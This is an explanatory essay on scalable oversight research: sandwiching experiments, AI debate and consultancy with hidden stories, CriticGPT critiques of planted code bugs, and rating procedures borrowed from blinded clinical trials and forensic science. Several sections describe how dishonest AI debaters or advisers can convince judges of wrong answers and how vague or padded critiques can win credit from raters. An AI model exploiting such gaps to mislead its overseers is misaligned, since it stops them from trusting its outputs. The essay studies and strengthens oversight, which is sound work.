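Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name refers to a model whose ability lies between that of ordinary people and experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature.

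In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in which answer keys replaced the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

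| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model clearly did better than either alone, but the experiment was small. Five people worked on each test, and the researchers excluded the best performer from each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without the model, so they were poor stand-ins for overseers who lack the answers. The other four on MMLU still scored 57% on four-option questions, so they must have known many of the answers too.

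Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which someone overseeing work on an unsolved problem would not. This feedback could have taught them when to trust the chatbot, but their accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves of the test, so they probably learned little from it.

### What the participants already knew

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations to find the source of the improvement. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. But in 399 attempts at MMLU questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the correct answer and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The pattern also appeared when the original team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

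Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they did not. A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. If participants knew 43% of the MMLU answers and guessed the rest, they would score about 57% alone, as they did. Suppose they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model was right 57% of the time:

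$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75$$

This is almost exactly what people and the model scored together. The match could be a coincidence, since the calculation assumes that people know which answers they know and that the model does no worse on the questions they find hard. But it shows that a team can improve this much without anyone catching a mistake by the model. As models learn more of what their overseers know, the strategy turns into accepting whatever the model says.

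The message counts are weaker evidence than they look. People probably send more messages when a question is hard, and they get more hard questions wrong, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped.

On QuALITY, the number of messages was not significantly related to accuracy. The stories were unfamiliar and too long to read in five minutes, so participants could rarely answer from their own knowledge. Instead, they asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can check a model's work, at least when they have the source.

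Neither result shows whether the model explained itself well. A participant who half remembers some chemistry can work from a muddled explanation to the right option and still get full credit.

### Questions that participants could not answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the model answered about 75% of them correctly, so someone who always accepted its answer would score about 75%.

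In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Participants got 55% right before the conversation. Afterwards, those who had read the arguments got 73% right and the others got 69%. This difference was not statistically significant, but the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* describes the experiment in full.

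In an unplanned analysis, the arguments did help when the model was wrong. But they also made people generally less willing to move towards the model's answer, which is a disadvantage when the model is usually right.

In 72 cases a participant chose the correct answer even though the model had got the question wrong beforehand. The researchers read these conversations and found that in 40 of them the participant had drawn out contradictions or worked out the answer from several replies. In another 20 the model had supported the correct answer this time. Only one participant reported already knowing the answer, so the questions had largely removed the advantage people had on MMLU.

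The main experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. They gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI tools, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%, again with no significant difference. Neither group did better than the 75% they could have scored by accepting every answer.

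Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident still after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many reasoned that the answer was probably right because they had found nothing to contradict it. But finding nothing means little if you don't know where to look, and a few minutes with the reference answer would have shown them which answers to reject. They accepted wrong answers because they knew too little, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

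The researchers also asked experts about the advice that accompanied GPT-4's twelve wrong answers. The experts thought 39% of the suggested points would probably lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. They presumably knew the correct answer, so the curse of knowledge may have made even 39% too optimistic.

### Debate over a hidden story

In a debate, an opponent can object to a false claim. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with people in every role, many of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters who could read a science-fiction story defended different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short, software-verified quotations. For comparison, other judges took part in what the researchers call consultancy, in which they questioned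 a single adviser who had the story and argued for the wrong answer half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story and question but had AI models argue before human judges.

| Who argued | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
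| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Hiding the story from judges prevents the most obvious form of silent repair. If a debater writes that "his reaction in the last scene proves it", a judge who knows the plot may remember the reaction and find the argument convincing, while a judge who has never read the story has to ask what happened. The precaution worked in the study by Michael and colleagues, where judges in 91% of debates began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

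However, judges knew that their task was to identify the answer the question's writer had marked as correct, so they could consider what the writer probably had in mind. After the debates, the debaters rated this official answer as fully ambiguous in about 10% of cases and as more likely wrong than right in about 3%. Michael and colleagues point out that no writer has marked a correct answer to a real user's question, and that resolving an ambiguity would depend on the user's situation and goals.

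Prior knowledge may have affected the analysis of the judges' mistakes. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that judges got wrong and attributed 38% of them partly to judges missing a clear argument from the honest debater. But the reviewers already knew the answer, like the radiologists who re-examined old X-rays. Some of those judges may have been inattentive, but others may have missed an argument that was clear only in hindsight.

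The debaters could make the same mistake. In 46% of the lost human debates, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. Khan and colleagues found poor use of evidence in 67% of the debates their judges got wrong. A debater who has read the whole story may overestimate what a short quotation conveys to someone who hasn't. Neither study tested this explanation, and choosing good evidence is difficult even without that mistake.

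### A missing story and a missing skill

A judge whose only disadvantage is not having read the story may need just one good quotation to find the answer. Both teams chose questions that readers with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the judges could probably have answered most of them by reading the text. But if a judge cannot follow advanced mathematics, a debater can quote the decisive line of a proof and the judge will still not understand why it is decisive.

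Much of the judges' accuracy also came from verified quotations. AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues limited debaters to arguments, and they did better with quotations alone than with both. Without quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Debate over a hidden story is therefore partly a test of finding evidence, and we should expect it to work less well when no short piece of evidence can settle the question.

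Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with AI judges on nine tasks. On tasks with a hidden article, debate made judges more accurate than they were alone, but no more accurate than judges who could read the article. On mathematics, logic and other tasks with nothing hidden, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. Kenton and colleagues call the judge in the hidden-article design "artificially" limited, but researchers still use the design. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) argues that the design makes the judge decide solely on the quality of the arguments, so the outcome depends more on reasoning skill.

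### Judges who already have an opinion

When an experiment hides nothing from the judge, the judge may already know the right answer or firmly believe the wrong one. A judge who knows the right answer can reach the right verdict even after a poor debate, so final accuracy does not show whether the debate helped.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, dealt with this by asking people for their opinion first. Their experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. They wrote a true and a false statement about each of many narrower questions, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements. The researchers recruited judges so that about half began with the right general view of the subject and half with the wrong one.

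Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not change significantly among judges who questioned a single adviser (consultancy), going from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results are better evidence about real gaps in expertise than the hidden-story experiments, because nobody withheld a document that would have settled the question. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only about eight points above it, and the consultancy group had less room to improve.

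In another experiment, people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was far from statistically significant, so it does not support Carro and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit of the debate carried over to the related question.

Combining judges' answers in a weighted vote helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when groups of similar AI judges discussed their answers, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it.

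AI judges without an assigned opinion could already answer most of the questions correctly before reading the debates. After reading them, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Because these judges were largely informed raters, the results are weak evidence of how AI judges would handle questions they cannot answer.

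### Critiques of planted bugs

A critic points out what is wrong with an answer instead of defending another one. To test a critic, researchers need answers with known flaws. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. After inserting a bug, the programmer described it as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to write comments on the flawed code.

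The people who judged these critiques knew about the bug. In training, the programmer who had planted it usually also rated the critiques. In the final tests, raters saw the original description of the bug. They answered the question "Did this critique point out the particular problem described just above?" on a scale from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included).

One example in the paper shows how a vague critique could gain credit. The code was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's full path started with those characters, so it would also accept a file in "/safedir2". CriticGPT explained that an attacker could exploit the check by giving a folder a similar name. If it had written only, "This path check may not be secure," a rater who had just read about "/safedir2" could easily have recognised this as a reference to the bug.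 A programmer who hadn't read the bug description would have learned only that something might be wrong with the line.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether raters gave credit for critiques like this. Some features of the study would have limited the problem. Each comment had to refer to a quoted piece of code, contractors had guidance on where to draw the line between scores, and more experienced reviewers checked some of their work. Quoting the code has limited value, though, because a vague comment on the right line may look even more like it identified the flaw.

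A critic can also gain credit by listing many possible problems. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include trivial or imaginary ones. If one of a critique's five claims is right, a rater with the description of the bug can pick it out at once, while a programmer without it has to investigate all five. The form accounted for this with separate questions about trivial complaints, imaginary bugs and length, but had none about whether someone without the description could find the bug from the critique.

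The researchers had good reasons for telling raters about the bug. Without that information, raters could overlook a serious problem that the critique had also missed, or be unable to check an obscure claim. Raters agreed more often when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained without planted bugs performed much worse. The higher agreement could reflect real successes, or gaps in the critiques that the raters all filled in the same way.

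### Critiques for people without the answer

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than experienced programmers who reviewed the code themselves, typically for about 50 minutes. The gap was large, and leniency toward vague comments could explain it only if raters were more lenient with the AI's comments than with people's. The raters did not know who had written each critique. Still, the comparison measures whether someone who already knows about the bug judges that the critique identifies it, not whether the critique would help someone who doesn't know about it.

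Two further tests came closer to that. CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that a previous rater had called flawless. When it reported one, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The reviewers who saw critiques had no description of a known bug, so they had to judge for themselves whether the reported problem was real. But the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and without an answer key, the test couldn't show whether reviewers had accepted problems that didn't exist.

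The other test did have an answer key. Programmers saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one right and one wrong, with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic, an early version given one attempt per solution, could not find the bugs at all. If so, the critic lacked the ability, and we can't tell from this test whether vague wording was also a problem.

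Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, scored critiques by how they affected a judge that didn't know the answer. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Hidden tests or the puzzle's answer then showed whether the weaker model was right. No rater who knew the answer read the critique, so its score could not rise because a rater recognised a flaw they already knew about.

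Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct ones as before. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. All the judges were AI models, so people may need clearer critiques than these judges did.

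### From solved tasks to unsolved ones

When researchers score an uninformed judge's verdict against an answer key, the judge cannot use the key to fill gaps in an argument. A high score is direct evidence that the method helped someone without the answer, provided that the judge really lacked it. When informed people decide whether a critique found the flaw, a high score shows only that they could match the critique to a flaw they already knew. To learn whether the critique would work on an unsolved task, researchers would still have to give it to someone who does not know the flaw.

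Even a correct verdict can be a guess. With two options, a judge who understands a share *u* of the debates and guesses the rest will have an accuracy of

$$u + \frac{1-u}{2}$$

Michael and colleagues report that judges were 84% accurate, which is what a judge would score by understanding 68% of the debates and guessing between two answers in the rest. A reviewer who knows the answer could ask judges to explain their choices, but might then use that knowledge to fill gaps in the explanations.

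The comparison condition also matters, because a method can beat consultancy in which the adviser is wrong half the time and still add nothing to simple trust. Judges in human consultancy of this kind scored 74%, far better than the 50% they would get by always believing the adviser. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people scored about the same but did no better than if they had believed everything. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people who use AI often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer, as in consultancy. Outside the laboratory, though, the model chooses which answer to defend and may usually be right. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its answer, it convinced AI judges equally often whether its choice was right or wrong.

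An overseer without an answer key can decide which verdicts to rely on only by how confident the judges are. On tasks with known answers, researchers can check how often confident judges are right. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges of debates without live questions were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Bowman and colleagues combined their participants' answers on MMLU and found that the combined answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time. An overseer who applied the 94% figure to a different kind of task would be assuming that judges' confidence is equally reliable there.

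The tasks may also be unusually favourable. The debate experiments used only questions on which careful readers had agreed on the answer, so each had an answer that people could recognise as right once they had the evidence. On work without clear criteria for success, such as the safety research that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, two well-informed experts may disagree about whether a critique has found a flaw, and no description written in advance can settle the disagreement.

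## Rating procedures that control what raters know and when

The people who run a rating project can't make raters forget an answer, but they can decide who sees it and when. Medical researchers have long used a similar precaution, and in some trials they have measured its effect by having people who had a piece of information and people who didn't judge the same patients.

### Blinded and unblinded assessors in clinical trials

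In a clinical trial, an outcome assessor judges how each patient has done, for example by deciding whether a wound has healed. A blinded assessor does not know which treatment the patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome.

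They compared the two sets of judgements using odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients who failed to recover divided by the number who recovered. An odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so treatments looked better to people who knew who had received them. For example, if 50% of control patients fail to recover and blinded assessors judge that 40% of treated patients fail to recover, the odds ratio is 0.67. Multiplying it by 0.64 gives 0.43, the odds ratio unblinded assessors would get if they judged that only 30% of treated patients had failed to recover.

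The unblinded assessors were more lenient than the blinded ones, recording 18% fewer failures in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. Equal leniency towards both groups would have distorted the comparison much less, just as overlooking the same flaw in two answers doesn't change how the answers rank.

The same team extended the comparison to scores on a scale in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013) and to the time until an event, such as the healing of a fracture, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014).

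| Outcome | Trials | How much unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | Odds ratio by 36% (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%) |
| Score on a scale | 16 | Effect size by 68% (14% to 230%) |
| Time until an event | 7 | Hazard ratio by 27% (7% to 43%) |

Each row uses a different measure, so the 68% does not mean that scales are twice as vulnerable as yes-or-no verdicts. The last row also leaves out four unusual trials that compared oral and intravenous versions of the same drug. In those trials, the unblinded assessors tended to favour the intravenous version, although it was the control treatment. Perhaps they expected it to work better, in which case the bias follows the assessor's expectations rather than the novelty of the treatment.

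The bias was hard to detect from how often assessors agreed. In the 12 trials of yes-or-no outcomes with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, but changing the verdicts on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between their results. Even when a developer's raters usually agree, bias could therefore still change which model wins.

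### Why a larger study found no average difference

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, reached a different result. The study, whose senior author was Hróbjartsson, covered 1,153 trials. Among 397 trials with subjective outcomes, it compared those with blinded assessors to those with unblinded assessors and found an average ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference. The effect did not clearly grow as outcomes became more subjective.

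The earlier reviews compared assessors within the same trial, while MetaBLIND compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not, and such trials can differ in many other ways. Suppose a treatment has an odds ratio of 0.60 in a trial with blinded assessors. A second trial has unblinded assessors, but it also accepts a wider range of patients and does less to make sure they follow the treatment, so its true odds ratio is a weaker 0.75. If its assessors' optimism multiplies that by 0.8, the second trial will also report 0.60, and blinding will seem to make no difference.

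Moustgaard and colleagues raise this possibility, but they expect most such differences to exaggerate the effect of blinding rather than hide it. They also note that some trials may have lost their blinding partway through, and that mistakes in classifying trials would push the result towards 1.

Other research is similarly divided. The review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four studies that compared different trials and also found a ratio of 1.01. A later comparison of 858 trials, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, found 1.00. But *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 41 studies that made comparisons between or within trials, and concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors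 overestimate effects on subjective outcomes, with a ratio of 0.69. *The impact of blinding on trial results* found signs of exaggeration in both types of comparison, but rated the evidence from within trials as more certain.

Comparisons within a trial are a better test of whether information changes a judgement, because the patients are the same. But few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may be unusual. The assessors can also differ in more than their knowledge. In one trial of treatments for facial wrinkles, the blinded assessors looked at photographs, while the unblinded assessor was the doctor who had treated the patients and inspected them in person. The results of MetaBLIND and the 2012 review may not conflict, since an average exaggeration of about 10% falls within both margins of error.

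These trials bear on AI ratings only by analogy. The assessors were blinded to the treatment, not to a correct answer. An unblinded surgeon may see healing because they hope for it, whereas an informed rater fills in a missing step because they know what it should be. The trials show that knowledge can change a professional's judgement of the same case, but they do not show how much a reference answer changes the rating of an AI's output. They are more useful as a guide to method. To measure the effect of a reference answer, researchers should compare raters with and without the answer on the same outputs, rather than compare separate labelling projects.

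### Recording a judgement before seeing the answer

In one procedure, the same rater judges each output before and after seeing the reference answer. The rater first reads the question and the output, writes down what the output tells the reader to do or believe, and scores its clarity. The rating software then locks these entries and reveals the reference answer. The rater scores accuracy and can add comments, but cannot change the earlier entries. The project keeps both scores.

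The written interpretation matters as much as the score because it lets someone tell one fault from another. The table shows four interpretations that someone rating router instructions might write.

| Output | Rater's interpretation before seeing the manual | What the manual then reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold the reset button until the power light flashes" | Hold the reset button and watch the power light | The output is clear and correct |
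| "Hold it until it flashes" | Hold one of the buttons, but I can't tell which | The output has a gap, which the rater noticed |
| "Hold it until it flashes" | Hold the pairing button | The output has a gap, which the rater did not notice |
| "Hold the pairing button until the power light flashes" | Hold the pairing button | The output is clear and false |

In the third row the rater might have given the output full marks for clarity. Only the written interpretation exposes the misunderstanding.

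OpenAI's summarisation labellers and GPQA's reviewers both worked in this order. Neither project measured how much it helped, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the hindsight experiments. A locked record does not depend on raters' memory or their ability to resist the bias.

The procedure takes longer than a single rating, and a rater can be uninformed about a question only once. If there are ten outputs for the same question, the rater has to judge all ten before seeing the answer. Even then, a clear and correct output early in the list can teach the rater the answer and make later, vaguer ones easier to follow. Randomizing the order for each rater spreads this effect evenly but does not remove it. Using a new rater for each output removes the effect but costs more.

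Committing to an early judgement may also bias later ones. A rater who has written that an answer is convincing may be reluctant to fail it a minute later. A second rater who has the reference answer from the start can check for this.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic examiners have a similar problem. They need to see a suspect's fingerprint to compare it with a smudged print from the crime scene, but seeing it can change what they notice in the smudged print. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. Government investigators found that circular reasoning contributed to the error, and the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect.

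The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues developed this idea into a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Dror explains in *Biased and Biasing* that information examiners need can also bias them, so withholding only irrelevant information isn't enough. Examiners therefore start with the evidence itself and receive the suspect's material only afterwards. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the letter forms in a disputed document before looking at the suspect's handwriting.

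An expanded version sets the order in which the examiner sees all the other information they need. Information comes earlier if it is less likely to bias the examiner, more objective and more relevant to the case. For example, a detective would watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements.

Experiments suggest that what examiners see first can bias their judgment. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. The researchers described one of the three, chosen at random, as having committed similar crimes before. Participants thought that person looked more like the criminal and picked them out more often. All three were presumably innocent, but 57% of participants identified one of them as the criminal. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition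 decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

These studies are evidence of the problem, but they don't test the remedy because they don't compare examiners who followed the sequence with examiners who saw everything at once. The criminal history in the face experiment was also irrelevant to the task, whereas a reference answer tells a rater something true about what the output should contain.

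For an AI-written proof, the procedure might have three stages. The grader first reads only the problem and the proof, and marks each step as justified, unjustified or unclear. Next, the grader receives the marking scheme and awards provisional points. The reference solution comes last because it gives the most detailed hints, and the grader must explain any change it prompts. Ma and colleagues found that adding a reference solution to a marking scheme raised AI judges' grades. A record from each stage would show which steps gained the extra credit and whether they deserved it.

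An AI judge can follow the same sequence if a program saves each verdict before adding more material to the prompt. Human raters need someone else to hold the material and release it in order. That person must also know the task well enough to decide which information is likely to bias a rater.

### Separate raters for clarity and accuracy

A project can avoid the timing problem by having different people judge clarity and correctness. Uninformed raters see what the intended reader would see and judge whether they can follow the output, while informed raters use the reference answer to judge whether it is true.

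*Making Science Simple* (2022) used the more common arrangement. Two experts in the subject rated computer-written summaries of scientific articles for the general public. They had each article's abstract and a reference summary, which helped them check the facts. But they also rated how comprehensible each summary would be to a non-expert, and their expertise and the extra texts made that harder to judge.

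*A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) used raters who were closer to the intended readers. They came from scientific and technical fields outside computer science, and judged whether a summary or an AI model's simplified version was easier to understand. They also marked difficult sentences and words. However, each rater saw both versions, so the original could explain something the simplified one had left out. Giving the two versions to different readers would prevent this, but would take more people to detect the same difference.

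The uninformed raters must resemble the people who will use the output. A network technician without the manual for a particular router still knows that routers usually have a reset button, so will be less confused than most customers. Finding suitably uninformed raters can be harder than finding experts, because raters learn the subject as they work.

A project also needs a rule for combining the two scores. If it averages them, a clear but false answer that scores 5 for clarity and 1 for accuracy will tie with an answer that scores 3 on both. Setting a minimum for each score avoids this. For RLHF, informed raters could first remove false answers, and uninformed raters could then choose between those that remain. This stops a clear falsehood from winning, but informed raters who rely on an incomplete reference would also remove correct answers that it omits.

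### Testing what readers can do

Uninformed raters can think they understand an output when they don't. A customer who reads "hold it until it flashes" and assumes the first "it" means the pairing button may call the instruction perfectly clear. Asking the customer to reset the router would reveal the mistake. This kind of test measures what someone can do after reading the output instead of their opinion of it.

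Comprehension questions are an easier substitute when readers can't carry out the task. An informed person writes questions about what the output should convey, and people who have only the output answer them. A comparison group answers the same questions without the output, because some readers will already know or guess the answers. If 80% of answers are right with the output and 30% without it, the output has raised the share of correct answers by 50 percentage points.

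*InfoLossQA* (2024) identifies what a simplified text has lost by turning each missing piece of information into a question and answer, such as "Which light should flash?" and "The power light". The paper tested whether AI models could replace the people who check these pairs. GPT-4o agreed with human raters as much as they agreed with each other on whether the pairs were correct and whether they covered the losses that people had found. It was unreliable at judging how well the pairs were worded.

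The wording of a comprehension question can reveal information that the AI output left out. For example, "How long should you hold the reset button?" reveals which button to use. A question such as "What should you do first?" avoids this problem. The question writer also already knows which button is meant, and so may not think to ask about it. One way around this is to collect uninformed readers' interpretations first, then write questions about the points on which they differ.

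A reader can give a wrong answer because the output is misleading or because they misunderstood it. If an output contains a false instruction to hold the pairing button and the reader answers "the pairing button", the reader has understood the output correctly. Scorers should therefore record separately whether the answer matches the output and whether it matches the reference answer.

Gap-filling tests leave fewer decisions to the question writer. In the simplest version, a program removes words from a text at regular intervals and readers try to restore them. To test a machine translation, researchers can instead remove words from a professional translation of the same text and check whether readers who see the machine translation restore more of them than readers who don't. Scoring is quick, but readers can often guess a missing word from grammar alone, and the removed words may not include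 the one detail that determines whether an instruction works.

Listeners can test how intelligible recorded speech is by writing down what they hear. If someone who has never seen a 50-word passage transcribes 40 words correctly, the recording is 80% intelligible to that listener. This avoids asking a therapist who knows the passage to estimate how clear it would be to a stranger. Each listener can hear a passage only once, because they would already know some of the words the second time.

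### Predicting a model from its explanation

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its own answer by checking whether it helps someone predict that answer. Hase and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call the person or model making the prediction a simulator. They used another language model in their experiments. The simulator predicts the answer from the question alone, then from the question and the explanation together. The improvement in its predictions should show how much the explanation reveals about the model's reasoning.

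But an explanation can give uninformed raters the answer in the middle of the test. If it reads "I chose Paris because Paris is correct", raters can easily predict the model's answer but learn nothing about how the model reached it.

Hase and colleagues adjust for this by asking whether the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation without the question. If it can, they count the explanation as leaking. For each explanation *i*, the gain is

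$$d_i = \text{correct}(\text{question and explanation}) - \text{correct}(\text{question alone})$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. They average the gains for leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, then give the two averages equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{leaking}} + \bar{d}_{\text{non-leaking}}}{2}$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy by 45 percentage points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The ordinary average gain is 37 points. The adjusted score is 25, so the model earns less credit for leaking its answers.

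Hase and colleagues point out that leaking is not necessarily a fault, because a good explanation may naturally mention its conclusion. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) notes that the adjustment also becomes fragile when nearly every explanation leaks. If 98 of the 100 explanations leaked, half of the score would depend on the other two. Alternatively, people can read an explanation and predict the model's answer to a new question, where knowing that it answered "Paris" last time helps much less.

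A high score would not mean that the model's answer is right, because an explanation can make a model's mistakes perfectly predictable. This test therefore has to accompany a check for accuracy.

### An experiment to measure silent repair

These procedures aim to limit silent repair, but a project also needs to know how much of it its raters do. It can measure this by giving the answer to a random half of its raters and planting gaps in a random half of its outputs.

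The researchers start with outputs that are correct and complete. They make a second version of each with one gap, for example by changing "the reset button" to "it". A few people from the intended audience then try to use both versions, to confirm that the gap causes trouble. In the main experiment, each rater sees only one version of an output. Only some raters receive the reference answer, but all use the same form.

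That form should be the one the project normally uses, because telling people to hunt for gaps makes them more attentive. If it asks raters to flag problems, the researchers count how often they flag each planted gap. Suppose uninformed raters flag 70% and informed raters flag 45%. Knowledge has removed 25 of the original 70 points:

$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{70 - 45}{70} = \frac{25}{70} \approx 36\%$$

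How many judgements this takes depends on the size of the difference. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the usual approximation for the number in each group is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.45 \times 0.55}{(0.70 - 0.45)^2} \approx 58$$

Researchers would need about 58 independent judgements of flawed outputs in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference this large. Judgements by the same rater are not fully independent if some raters flag much more than others. If each rater judges ten outputs and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is 0.1, the researchers would need 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 110 in each group.

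Researchers need the sound outputs, even though there is nothing in them to repair, to tell whether uninformed raters are better at detecting gaps or just more severe. Suppose the results for both versions look like this.

| Raters | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| Informed | 45% | 10% | 35 points |

The uninformed raters flagged more gaps, but they also flagged a third of the sound outputs, which had no gap. A gap raised the flag rate by 35 percentage points in both groups, so the repair rate is 0 when the penalty is measured against sound outputs. The calculation that gave 36% assumed that nobody flags a sound output. If both groups had flagged 10% of the sound outputs, the penalty would have been 60 points among uninformed raters and 35 among informed raters, and the repair rate would have been 42%.

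Testing for a difference between the penalties takes more data, because chance affects all four percentages. In the example with 10% of sound outputs flagged, the researchers would need about 80 independent judgements in each of the four combinations, or 320 altogether. This is still small compared with the thousands of comparisons in many RLHF datasets.

Testing raters on a separate set of outputs with planted falsehoods would measure how much having the answer helps them detect errors. The same design works for AI judges if they did not learn the answers in training.

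### Raters who cannot understand the task

Most of these procedures need raters who don't have the answer but could understand a good output. If the task is too difficult for those raters, their part of the procedure fails. Someone who doesn't know what a prime number is will find every proof in number theory unclear, including the best ones. Their judgement before seeing the answer will be a guess, and readers like them will do no better on comprehension questions with the proof than without it.

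The repair experiment would expose this problem but could not solve it. If uninformed raters flag 50% of flawed proofs and 50% of sound ones, there is no penalty for flaws that prior knowledge could reduce, and the formula for the repair rate divides by zero. Researchers can run a small version first to find out whether raters can tell flawed proofs from sound ones. Recchia and colleagues found that more time and web access don't guarantee that they can.

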